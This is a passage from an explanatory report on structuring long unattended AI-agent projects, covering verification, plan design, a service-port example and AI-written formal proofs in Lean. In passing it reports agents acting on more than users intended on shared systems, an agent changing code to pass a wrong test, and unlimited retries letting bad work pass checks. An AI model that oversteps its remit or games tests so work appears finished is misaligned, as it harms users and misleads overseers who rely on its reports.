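(*m* + *c*) / (*m* *p*ᵐ)

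Checking only at the end takes about 14,900 steps' worth of work, because the agent usually has to start again several times. Checking after every step takes about 22,000, nearly all of it for the checks themselves, while checking every 100 steps takes about 2,430. When checks take little work and errors are rare, the best spacing is roughly the square root of the ratio of the work per check to the error rate, here √(10/0.001) = 100 steps. An error rate four times as high would halve the spacing.

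This calculation leaves out some reasons to check earlier. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history can cause further errors, and in a real project other units may already depend on a faulty one by the time a check finds it. But a check needs something to test, and half a function may not run.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took short units and frequent checks to an extreme. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call proposed one move and received only the information needed for that move. The system made several calls for each move until one answer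 led the vote by a set margin, and it discarded answers whose length or format suggested that the model was confused.

Voting can catch errors without a separate test, and it becomes much more reliable as the required margin grows. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, there is only one possible wrong answer, and an answer wins once it leads by *k* votes. The odds that the right answer wins are then 99ᵏ to 1. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. A margin of three votes raises it to about 36%, and a margin of four raises it to about 99% while adding roughly one vote per move.

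The result shows that a model with a noticeable error rate can complete a very long chain of steps. But few projects divide into steps as neatly as this puzzle, which has a known procedure for choosing every move and whose whole state fits in a short prompt.

Voting also requires the errors in different votes to be independent. If a model makes the same mistake most of the time at a particular step, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win. Sinha and colleagues found that combining the outputs of parallel attempts on their task did not reproduce the gains from using a larger model.

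Zhao's restart experiment is the closest 2026 evidence on dividing work into short units that each start fresh, and it supports this approach. However, Zhao supplied the correct intermediate value from outside, and the experiment did not test voting.

### Where checking stops helping

The formula for checked units assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. For some units that chance is zero, so any attempt the test accepts is wrong. An agent with unlimited retries will eventually get a wrong attempt accepted, and if the test catches 95% of bad units, this takes 20 attempts on average. The report will then show the unit as finished after repeated attempts.

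Limiting retries removes most of this danger with little downside. With three attempts allowed, a bad version of an impossible unit gets through 14% of the time instead of always. A unit that the agent gets right nine times in ten will fail all three checks less than once in a thousand tries. Three rejections in a row are therefore good evidence that the unit is the problem, and that someone should divide it differently, supply missing information or give it to a stronger model.

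Errors are harder to catch when the test contains the same mistake as the agent's work. Suppose a request says that prices include tax, but the agent reads it as saying they do not. If the agent also writes the tests, they will probably contain the same mistake, and the program will pass. Agents are also poor judges of their own work. In the example with 100 units and a test that catches 99% of bad ones, suppose that the test shares 5% of the agent's errors and never catches those. The chance of a perfect project falls from 89% to 52%, or to 10% if 20% of the errors are shared.

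Adding another test helps only if it catches bad units that the existing tests miss. If two tests each catch 95% of bad units and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 99.75%, which raises the chance of a perfect project from 57% with one test to 97% with both.

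## What makes a plan executable without its author

People who carry out their own plans can fill the gaps from memory. An agent in a fresh session has only the written plan and the project's files, and there may be nobody to answer its questions. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025), a template for long coding runs, says to write plans for a complete beginner with no memory of earlier plans. OpenAI reports that Codex, using a very similar document, worked for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

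### A three-week plan to port a web service

Suppose a company runs a hotel-booking service written in Node.js and wants an agent to rewrite it in the programming language Go within three weeks. Other programs use the service through 60 endpoints, addresses that each accept one kind of request, such as "show this booking". The company has recorded two weeks of real requests, with the responses and the relevant database contents at the time.

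The plan has 65 units of work, one for each of the 60 endpoints and five others. The table shows those five and two of the endpoint units.

| Unit | Test | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison tool | The old service matches its own recordings, and the tool finds all ten faults planted in a copy | Nothing |
| Database code | The new code reads and writes the same rows as the old code in 5,000 recorded operations | Comparison tool |
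| Login | The new code accepts and rejects the same logins as the old code, including expired ones | Database code |
| "Show booking" endpoint | 2,000 recorded requests get the same responses, apart from the time stamp | Login |
| "Refund payment" endpoint | The response and the database change match the recording, and a simulated payment provider receives exactly one refund | Login |
| Trial beside the old service | For five days the new service receives copies of live requests, with no unexplained differences in the last two | All 60 endpoints |
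| Switch-over | The new service handles 1% of users for a day without extra errors, and the agent has rehearsed switching back | Trial and a person's approval |

Companies have completed ports like this. Checkly's *We Let AI Agents Rewrite a 92M-Message-a-Day Service in Go* credits the port's success to tests the company built before the agent wrote any code. In Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?*, agents turned 86 Go services into one TypeScript service in about two weeks, and the same tests ran against the old and new versions. Both describe successful projects, so they don't show how often such ports fail.

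The plan needs the old database contents because a response depends on stored data as well as the request. Before replaying a recorded request to test a service, PayU restores the temporary data that the service read when it first handled the request.

### Results, units and interfaces

An executable plan describes its final state by results that someone can check, such as "all 60 endpoints give the recorded responses". "Rewrite the request handlers in Go" describes an activity, and an agent could complete it with a program that doesn't start. OpenAI's template makes the same distinction between a web page that returns "OK" at a stated address and a note that the agent "added a HealthCheck struct".

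The description of the final state also has to include what must not change. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured what happens when a task description omits information or leaves it ambiguous. Without a clear goal, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. Without clear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0. A missing constraint is therefore harder to notice than a missing goal, because the run can still look successful. If the hotel company needs customer data to stay on its own servers, the plan has to include that requirement.

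The agent also needs to be able to test each unit separately. In the port, it can test "show booking" while 50 other endpoints don't exist yet. Otherwise, faults can be hard to locate. In an example from Anthropic, a single agent built a program for making video games, and the characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to input. The connection between the characters' definitions and the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. Anthropic also built a version in stages, with 27 test criteria for the level editor stage alone. The finished game was playable, but that run cost more than 20 times as much.

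Units that pass their own tests can still fail together, so a plan needs to state the interfaces between them. An interface specifies what one unit may request from another and what it will get back. For example, a request to the database code for a booking might return the price in cents, or a "not found" error. If the plan didn't specify cents, one agent could store the price in cents while another reads it as euros, and each agent's code could pass tests based on its own assumption.

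*The Specification Gap* (2026) compared a single agent with separate agents that each wrote part of the same program, on 51 tasks. When the descriptions named the data structures and gave examples of their use, the single agent's programs passed 88.6% of the tests and the separate agents' combined work passed 58.2%. Both figures fell as the researchers removed detail. Stated interfaces help, but even the fullest descriptions left a 30-point gap, so the plan also needs tests of the units working together. In the port, the trial beside the old service is one such test.

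### The order of the work

An agent that knows the dependency order can tell which units it can start and which ones a fault could affect. The port has 65 units, but its longest dependency chain has only six: the comparison tool, the database code, login, any one endpoint, the trial and the switch-over. A fault in one endpoint affects only that endpoint until the trial, but a fault in the database code can affect all 60 endpoints. The agent should therefore test the database code most thoroughly, and perhaps port three very different endpoints before starting the rest.

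If the plan listed the endpoints alphabetically and left out login, the agent might invent a temporary login check for "cancel booking" and copy it into 20 other endpoints before anyone noticed.

Before porting all of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust, the developer Jarred Sumner wrote down translation rules and had Claude try them on three of the 1,448 files, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Separate sessions criticized the result. Sumner then divided the files among 64 agents, which still interfered with each other's work at first. Anthropic reports that the port produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks. When nobody knows the order of a project's tasks at the start, the agents can extend the dependency graph as they work, as they did in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

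### Decisions made in advance or delegated

The tests won't settle every choice the agent faces. Suppose the old service rounds certain refunds incorrectly. The plan can specify what to do ("reproduce the old behavior and list suspected faults in a file") or explicitly delegate the decision within limits ("correct rounding errors of up to one cent and record each correction"). An instruction like "handle refunds sensibly" neither specifies the behavior nor defines what the agent may change.

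Agents often guess when a plan leaves such gaps. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested them on incomplete instructions for operating computer systems. On shared systems, such as those that direct traffic or release new software, the rate at which agents acted on more than the user intended reached 60–77%. The main cause was an unclear target. Vague wording about the purpose did less harm when there was only one possible target, so naming the exact resource is an easy precaution. The harness also affects whether an agent asks, as the same model asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another.

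A company may want to keep some decisions for its own staff. When Meltwater (2026) rebuilt an old application with AI, its engineers decided how to untangle the data shared between old databases and which other services to connect. Staff also have to write their decisions down where the agent can find them. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) warns that private messages and hallway conversations give agents no context. If two engineers agree over lunch to keep the rounding error, the agent may still correct it.

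Sessions with a person present give some idea of how many decisions a plan has to cover. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four exchanges, so people could make planning decisions as the work progressed. Someone writing a plan for an agent to carry out unattended has to make those decisions beforehand or leave them to the agent.

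The study also found that 15% of sessions with novice users ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. A model rated users' expertise partly by how precisely they gave directions and what they asked Claude to verify. Good plans also include precise directions and checks, but the study is only indirect evidence about plans. The model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and the study left out runs without a person present.

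### Records, undoing and changes of plan

The agent has to record its progress outside the context window. For the port, a file could list each endpoint as not started, passing or blocked, with the latest test output and the reason for any exception. If the conversation is the only record, a summary may omit why "refund payment" rounds differently, and a later session may mistake the difference for a bug and remove it. OpenAI's template requires a log of progress, surprises and decisions, complete enough for an agent to restart from the plan alone.

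The agent also has to keep consulting the plan. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), Liu, Dehghan and colleagues had agents repair reported bugs and repeated the plan in the prompt every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs with the reminders.

A mistake does less damage if the agent can undo the step that caused it. In the port, the new service runs beside the old one on a copy of the database, so the agent can delete its work and start again. Switching to the new service and deleting the old database affect real customers, so the plan requires a person's approval for both. A riskier plan would change the live database in the first week, which could leave the company with no working service if the port stalled. InfoQ (2026) describes how the software company Datadog avoided this risk when it replaced the database behind one of its services. Two versions of the service handled the same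 requests, a separate program compared their responses, and engineers could move users between the versions.

Finally, a plan needs a rule for what to do when it proves wrong. In the port, the rule could be to mark an endpoint as blocked after three failed tests and move on, but to stop and call a person if five endpoints fail for the same reason. The agent may split or reorder units, but not change the tests or the final state. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, examined 50 failed coding runs and found that agents without such a rule often made a superficial repair, ran the same command, got the same error and repeated this until they ran out of steps, without recognizing that their plan was invalid.

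### "Make the service easier to maintain"

Now suppose the company asks the agent to spend the three weeks making the service easier to maintain. The agent can split large files, rename functions and add comments, but the company hasn't specified a result that would show whether any of this helped, so no unit can have a test that relates to the goal. The interfaces and the order of work are unknown, because nobody has said which parts need to change. The company also hasn't settled or delegated the trade-offs, such as whether to rely on more outside software to have less code. A rule for changing the plan would never be triggered, since no result could show that the plan was wrong.

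The agent could still keep a progress record and undo its steps, but the record would be a list of activities.

The company can fix much of this by finding out what made maintenance expensive. Suppose its developers find that five kinds of change took up most of their time last year. One was adding a field to bookings, which meant editing seven files. The goal could then be: "A developer new to the service can make each of these changes in half the time, and all recorded requests still get the same responses." Each kind of change becomes a unit. To test whether the goal has been met, developers or fresh agent sessions make similar changes to the old and new versions, including some that the agent did not see while it worked.

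The repaired plan has all the properties of the port, but it measures maintenance by last year's changes, and next year's may differ. Someone at the company has to decide whether the new goal is close enough to what they wanted.

Open-ended goals can also help agents find tasks with measurable results. In Anthropic's account of human-agent teams, people set a broad goal and choose which agents may suggest work towards it. One team's goal was to "make product onboarding more helpful". An agent suggested clearer error messages, and more users completed onboarding the following week.

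### How much detail a plan should contain

A detailed plan removes guesswork, but the agent will probably build on any mistake the plan contains. A looser plan lets the agent respond to what it finds and relies more on the agent's judgment. OpenAI's template calls for full file paths, function names and exact commands, while Anthropic's planner for building applications left such detail out.

The two approaches overlap. OpenAI also tells authors to leave incidental details of the code open, and Anthropic's agents agreed on detailed tests just before building each stage. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the stages, and the coding agent still worked coherently for more than two hours.

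*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests testing whether a specification is detailed enough by having two engineers or two models build from it independently. Any difference in how their programs behave reveals an ambiguity. The paper recommends describing what the program should do, rather than how, in under 1,500 words. The port's plan can be short because the recordings specify each endpoint's behavior in far more detail than prose could.

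Liu and colleagues showed experimentally how a plan can both help and hurt. They collected 21,120 runs by four models under eight versions of a plan. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, repair the code and check the repair. Every model fixed fewer bugs without a plan. But in some cases an agent fixed the bug only when it had no plan. Under the standard plan, it had written an incorrect test and then kept changing the code to pass it.

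Liu and colleagues also conclude that a bad plan is worse than none, because removing a single useful step could do more harm than removing the whole plan. Part of this effect comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which often produced malformed commands when the plan changed. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier on bug repair, a much shorter job than a three-week port.

*LongCLI-Bench* tested plans on longer work, using 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. Feng and colleagues compared agents working alone with agents that had one of three kinds of help. With self-correction, the agent received test feedback and tried again, for up to three rounds in total. With a human plan, the agent received the key steps from people but no code. With human guidance, the agent could ask a person for advice up to three times.

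| Help | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex: passed | Minutes | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: passed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-correction | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Human guidance | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Human plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Human plans and guidance helped more than self-correction, but a plan alone beat self-correction by less than one task in 20. The difference in time was larger, with planned agents taking well under half as long as self-correcting ones. The researchers had already built a solution to every task, so their plans may have contained knowledge that an ordinary author would lack. Self-correcting agents also had unusual help, because they received feedback from the tests that decided their score. The port combines a human plan with self-correction,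 which the study did not test.

A plan can also leave out details at the start if someone is there to provide them later. In *RealCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same 101 tasks in two ways, either with the full specification at the start or with a simulated user who released it gradually. Overall pass rates were about the same. An unattended agent has no one to supply missing details, so its plan needs to include those it cannot work out from the files or the tests.

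### Checking a plan before the agent runs it

Software can find some faults in a plan before the agent acts. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) describes a system in which a language model translates a written plan into a formal model, and a program called a model checker tests whether the plan obeys stated rules.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its plan directly in a formal language, as a graph of states connected by actions and conditions. A verifier then checks that every action has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every possible path obeys the rules. For example, one airline rule requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that the customer has not already taken any of its flights. The verifier rejects a plan that checks only the booking date, and the agent has up to eight retries to repair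 it.

Plans become harder to verify as they grow, so He and colleagues built a library of sub-plans for common procedures. Each sub-plan has a contract that states what it needs at the start and guarantees at the end. The verifier treats a sub-plan as a single action and uses only its contract. This reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

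With the whole system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Checking the plan beforehand was only part of the reason. In tests on two other models, adding this check to a plain plan raised success from 44% to 46% for one and left the other at 32%. Rule-breaking fell to zero only when the system also blocked forbidden actions during the run.

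*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that formally verified systems have so far handled plans of about 5 to 30 actions. It proposes checking longer plans in segments, though nobody has yet shown that this works at scale. Each segment has a contract that states what it guarantees if its assumptions hold. If every segment meets its contract, and the guarantees of earlier segments cover the assumptions of later ones, the guarantees extend to the whole plan. In the port, login would guarantee that every request it passes on comes from a valid user, and the endpoints would assume this.

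Dantas and colleagues think the main bottleneck is translating ordinary language into formal rules. On one benchmark, 96.1% of the formal descriptions that models wrote were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. A dangerous plan can pass verification if the rule it is checked against is wrong. The researchers therefore had people review the rules, which took a few hours for each set of tasks, but still found and corrected some errors when they audited the results.

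The agent chooses most of the port's actions as it reads the old code, so there is no list of them to verify in advance. The switch-over, however, might have ten steps and a few strict rules, such as never deleting the old database before restoring a backup of it on another machine. Current verifiers can check a plan of that size, and it covers the steps that the company cannot undo.

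## Formal proofs written by agents over several weeks

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, after earlier attempts at the project had failed. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, so the agents' task was to write out a known argument in Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify line by line. Wiles's 129-page proof leaves out steps that experts can fill in, and it builds on a large body of earlier work, little of which existed in Lean.

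Anthropic reports that the agents in the early attempts made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab. The successful attempt kept its plan on Prove2Me, a platform that members of the lab had helped build. Because Lean was the success test throughout, the project comes close to an experiment on plan structure.

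### From a statement to an accepted proof

Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by typing the word "sorry". A team could write an outline full of such gaps in a shared set of files and have agents fill them in. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) explains that this works badly for large teams, because agents that edit the same files interfere with each other and Lean has to recompile every file that depends on a changed one.

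Prove2Me instead keeps each theorem statement on its own card, which nobody can edit once the platform has accepted it. The card includes a description in ordinary language so agents can search for existing results. Proofs go into separate files. An agent can prove a statement outright, or it can split the statement by submitting a "proof-sketch", a complete argument that relies on other statements, including unproved ones. Other agents can then work on the unproved statements.

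Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube. If someone picks more than half of the 2ⁿ corners, at least one of them shares an edge with √*n* or more of the others. The proof-sketch relies mainly on three lemmas about matrices (tables of numbers) and their eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from a matrix:

1. A certain matrix that describes the cube has √*n* as half of its eigenvalues and −√*n* as the other half.
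2. If someone keeps only the rows and columns for the chosen corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √*n*.
3. Some chosen corner has at least as many chosen neighbors as that largest eigenvalue.

An agent can prove any of the three without downloading the main theorem. When the last one is finished, the platform marks the main theorem as proved. Nobody can change a statement, so the proofs that rely on it cannot be broken by a later edit. Agents can also submit a disproof. In this project, one agent's proof sketch relied on a statement that a second agent disproved. The first agent then posted a corrected statement with the missing condition, and the team proved that one instead.

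In the Fermat run, agents used the graph to choose which statement to attempt next. Other agents reviewed statements before proving began and caught several false ones, but the reviews were fallible. On the last day, one reviewer approved a lemma after arguing one case only in words. Another agent then computed that case and showed that the lemma was false, before anyone had started on a proof. Two days earlier, an agent had found a false statement at 10:10, and by 12:54 the team had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it.

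When an agent submitted a proof, the platform compiled it and checked that it proved exactly the statement on the card, with no gaps and no added assumptions. If so, the platform updated the card and any others that were missing only that result. An agent proved the last open statement at 10:00 pm on the eleventh day. Within seconds, the platform marked the rest of the tree as proved, including two of the deepest parts of the argument and Fermat's Last Theorem.

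The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, each with its own card, and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. It is about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. Dozens of agents produced about six billion output tokens, roughly 200,000 per theorem. That output alone would fill 6,000 context windows of a million tokens each, so no agent could have held the whole project in its context.

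A project of this size also needs a very reliable test. Without checks, if each theorem independently had a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all 29,511 were correct would have been about one in seven trillion.

### How far the comparison carries

Moving to Prove2Me changed several things at once. Anthropic credits the dependency graph, the faster compiling that came from separating statements from proofs, and the search function that helped agents reuse results. The successful run also had a new harness. Nobody has tested these changes separately, so any one of them could account for most of the improvement.

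Other differences between the attempts are unclear because Anthropic does not report how many failed, how long they ran, or whether they used the same model and number of agents. The successful run also built on the failed attempts, which contributed about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof, or roughly 735,000 lines.

Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with four smaller projects on Prove2Me. Stronger models and a better harness arrived together, so the team would have to hold the model fixed and change only the harness to separate their effects. DAPLab nevertheless takes the Fermat result as evidence that an agent's environment matters as much as its model. The comparison supports the weaker conclusion that a capable model can fail at a long project without a good shared record.

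Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run, which used neither Prove2Me nor a researcher's direction. A lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. To coordinate, they claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in an ordinary database.

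The second team still had a shared record of its progress, though it did not need a platform designed for mathematics. It also had a newer model and a large head start. Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones toward it), the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The first team started with one statement. The second run therefore does not show that agents can now do without a plan.

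A shortage of computing resources can also end a run that has a good plan. Before Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine, more than half of its runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

### What people supplied

After the one-line goal, people's only direct input in the first run was occasional messages. For example, Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group developed Prove2Me, wrote that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

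The agents also had a published argument to follow, in a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. It assumes that Fermat's equation has a solution and uses the solution to construct an unusual curve. A theorem of Barry Mazur's establishes a property of the curve that later steps need. Wiles's argument connects the curve to a modular form, a highly symmetric function, and a theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then implies that there is a modular form of a kind that cannot exist. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that this argument is not the modern proof he has been formalizing at Imperial College London.

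The proof also builds on Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, and adapts 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier project on a special case of the theorem. Mathematicians had thus already settled the main route and formalized some of the groundwork. For their part of the planning, the agents broke this route into tens of thousands of statements that Lean could check.

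The agents were poor at predicting how long the parts would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed another "1–3 weeks" for finishing Mazur's theorem. That afternoon they cut this to "days to ≈a week", and at about 9:40 pm they proved the last part. On the tenth day, an agent completed a step labeled "weeks" in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part in another form.

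Some time estimates were too low. An agent checking a lemma labeled as taking days found that it depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project expected to take months. The dependency graph accurately listed the open statements, but the team still had to guess how difficult each one was.

### What Lean could not check

Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot determine in advance whether an unproved statement is true. If the statement is false, Lean rejects every attempted proof, and an agent could keep trying until the budget runs out. Reviewing statements before trying to prove them therefore protected the team's time more than the correctness of the final theorem.

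Lean also doesn't check whether a statement is useful. A proof-sketch partly helps by showing, before anyone works on the smaller statements, that they would be enough to prove the larger one. But one of them may still be harder to prove than necessary. On the tenth day, one statement would have needed difficult analysis, so an agent replaced it with an algebraic version that could build on results the team already had.

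A formal statement can also differ from the claim it is meant to express. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of statements with accepted proofs were faithful to the original. Prove2Me normally has a person review a project's goal, definitions and milestones. To help people who do not read Lean, an agent that has not seen the source translates the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the source.

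This risk was small for the final theorem, which takes only a few lines to state, but it applied to the intermediate results. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used one AI agent to compare selected parts of the proof with the cited papers and a second to check the comparison. Some results covered only the special curves that the argument needs, and others used different definitions from those in the papers. Asher found no mathematical error, but the proof contains only a restricted version of Ribet's theorem.

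### Checking the whole proof

A "Proved" mark on the platform meant only that the individual pieces had passed. In principle, two statements could each be proved by relying on the other, so that both passed separately but together proved nothing. When a member of Anthropic's staff asked that evening whether the whole theorem was formalized, an agent replied that an independent recheck was still pending. The team ran further checks on the complete proof over the following days.

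| Check | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, on each card | The proof works if the statements it relies on are true | Proofs could rely on each other in a circle |
| Lean, on the whole tree as one project | The pieces fit together and rest only on Lean's three standard axioms | The final statement could differ from Fermat's |
| Comparator | The final statement matches one in a short reference file | Lean's kernel could have a bug |
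| nanoda | A separately written kernel accepts the proof | Both kernels could have the same bug |

Comparator, a tool for judging Lean proofs, also replayed the Fermat proof from the beginning through the kernel, the part of Lean that checks finished proofs. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, users can also have the tool run nanoda, another proof checker. Anthropic ran nanoda with small changes for speed that did not alter its rules for judging proofs.

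A bug reported in September 2026 shows why it matters which axioms a proof uses. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes how it got Lean to display a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem as correct. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text string. When the requested position was far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original. An author could use both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

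The false proof relied on the result of compiled code, not on a fault in the kernel. Lean records this reliance as an additional axiom, so anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen four instead of the usual three. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, including those the Fermat project used, but Anthropic's build fails if the proof depends on any axiom beyond the standard three. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and resolved the rest within five days.

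Even with a test this strict, someone has to check how a proof passed. A person who checked only whether proofs passed in Lean would have accepted the false one.

### The classification of finite simple groups

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof more than three times as long, this one of the classification theorem for finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The theorem lists all of them, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional cases. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the Lean proof has about 43.1 million lines.

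People had a larger part in this project than in the Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. The team gave the agents a blueprint at the start, with 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the project was divided further into about 380 smaller tasks. The project's success does not by itself show how much the blueprint or the staff's direction contributed.

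The published proof also contained errors. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 departures from the literature that were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网, a 1986 proof of this theorem relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom consulted experts and took another route, for which it proved a new theorem.

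A plan can therefore follow respected publications exactly and still contain impossible tasks. Even one missing condition can make a statement false as written. Repeated failures to prove a statement look much the same whether it is false or just difficult.

A team led from Tsinghua University had already formalized four theorems on the way to the classification. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes the team's system, FormaTheoria, which keeps a map of the proof and records failed approaches so that agents do not repeat them. If something is in doubt, it pauses and asks a person to decide. Its longest run lasted 9.17 days and went through hundreds of compactions. This is some of the best evidence that a project can survive having its context repeatedly summarized, at least when the map is stored outside the context window and Lean checks the results.

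The map for the last of the four theorems contains 30,298 definitions and results, and its longest dependency chain has 458 levels. If every item took equally long, an unlimited number of workers could finish about 66 times as fast as one. The Tsinghua team measured a 4.2-fold speedup from working in parallel. The items vary widely in length, and the system makes only one change at a time when that change could affect the whole project, so parallel workers would have trouble getting near the 66-fold limit.

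### A correct proof that is hard to reuse

The Fermat agents had to produce a proof that Lean would accept, and the result is poorly suited to other purposes. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with the human-written work at Imperial College. Claude reported that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. About a fifth of all lines are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

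Much of this follows from how Prove2Me divided the work. Each agent could prove its card without waiting for the others, so it often rewrote small lemmas that already existed. The search function covered the theorems on cards, but the half a million lemmas inside the proof files were harder to share. Lean accepts both copied and shared lemmas, so the success test did not discourage copying.

The proof is also hard to maintain. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Compiling everything from scratch takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine. According to Claude, the files would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical rules for accepting contributions, and people would do better to use them as a reference for writing new versions.

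The second Fermat run produced a much shorter proof, which suggests that some of the bulk was avoidable, although that team started with important pieces already in place. In November 2026 Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which was intended partly for reuse. It covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines. Other authors and agents can import its definitions and theorems into their own proofs, and each Lean declaration has a permanent link to the matching passage in the original text.

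## What makes a success test good enough for unattended work

Few fields have a success test as strict as Lean's proof checker. Agents working unattended on software, research or business tasks usually rely on weaker tests, and nobody is there to notice when bad work passes. How far a plan can rely on a test depends on six qualities: soundness, completeness, coverage, speed and cost, how precisely it locates faults, and independence from the agent.

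Suppose an agent has to write a program that calculates income tax. A sound test rejects bad work, which here means any program that gets the tax wrong. A complete test accepts good work, including a correct program that prints "1200.00" where the test's author expected "1,200". The earlier arithmetic measured soundness as the share of bad units that a check catches and completeness as the share of good units that it accepts.

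Some authors use "sound" and "complete" the other way round. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, on checking the output of automated theorem provers, calls a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if every fault it reports is real. Benchmark designers usually call it a false positive when a test accepts bad work and a false negative when it rejects good work.

A test's coverage is the share of the client's requirements that it checks. The tax test may catch every wrong amount, but the client may also want the program to keep salaries private and be easy to update when the rates change. So even if a test is sound for the condition it checks, work that the client would refuse can still pass it.

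| Type of test | Rejects bad work | Accepts good work | Coverage | Speed and cost | Locates the fault | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Almost always | Yes, if the proof is fully formal | The formal statement only | Seconds to hours | Exact line | High |
| Reference program | On the inputs tried | Not if an improvement changes the output | Behavior, including old bugs | Usually minutes | The input that gave a different output | High |
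| Test suite | In the cases it includes | Usually, unless the tests are too specific | Behavior that someone thought to test | Minutes to run, often days to write | The failing case | High if the agent did not write it |
| Performance threshold | If the measurement is steady | Depends on where the threshold lies | One number | Minutes to hours | Poorly | High |
| Rubric scored by a model | Inconsistently | Inconsistently | Potentially broad | Minutes, cheap | Written reasons, sometimes wrong | Low if a similar model did the work |
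| Human review | Often | Inconsistently | Broad, including unstated wishes | Minutes to days of skilled time | Written comments | High |
| Real-world outcome | Eventually, apart from luck | Eventually, apart from luck | Broad | Weeks to years | Poorly | High |

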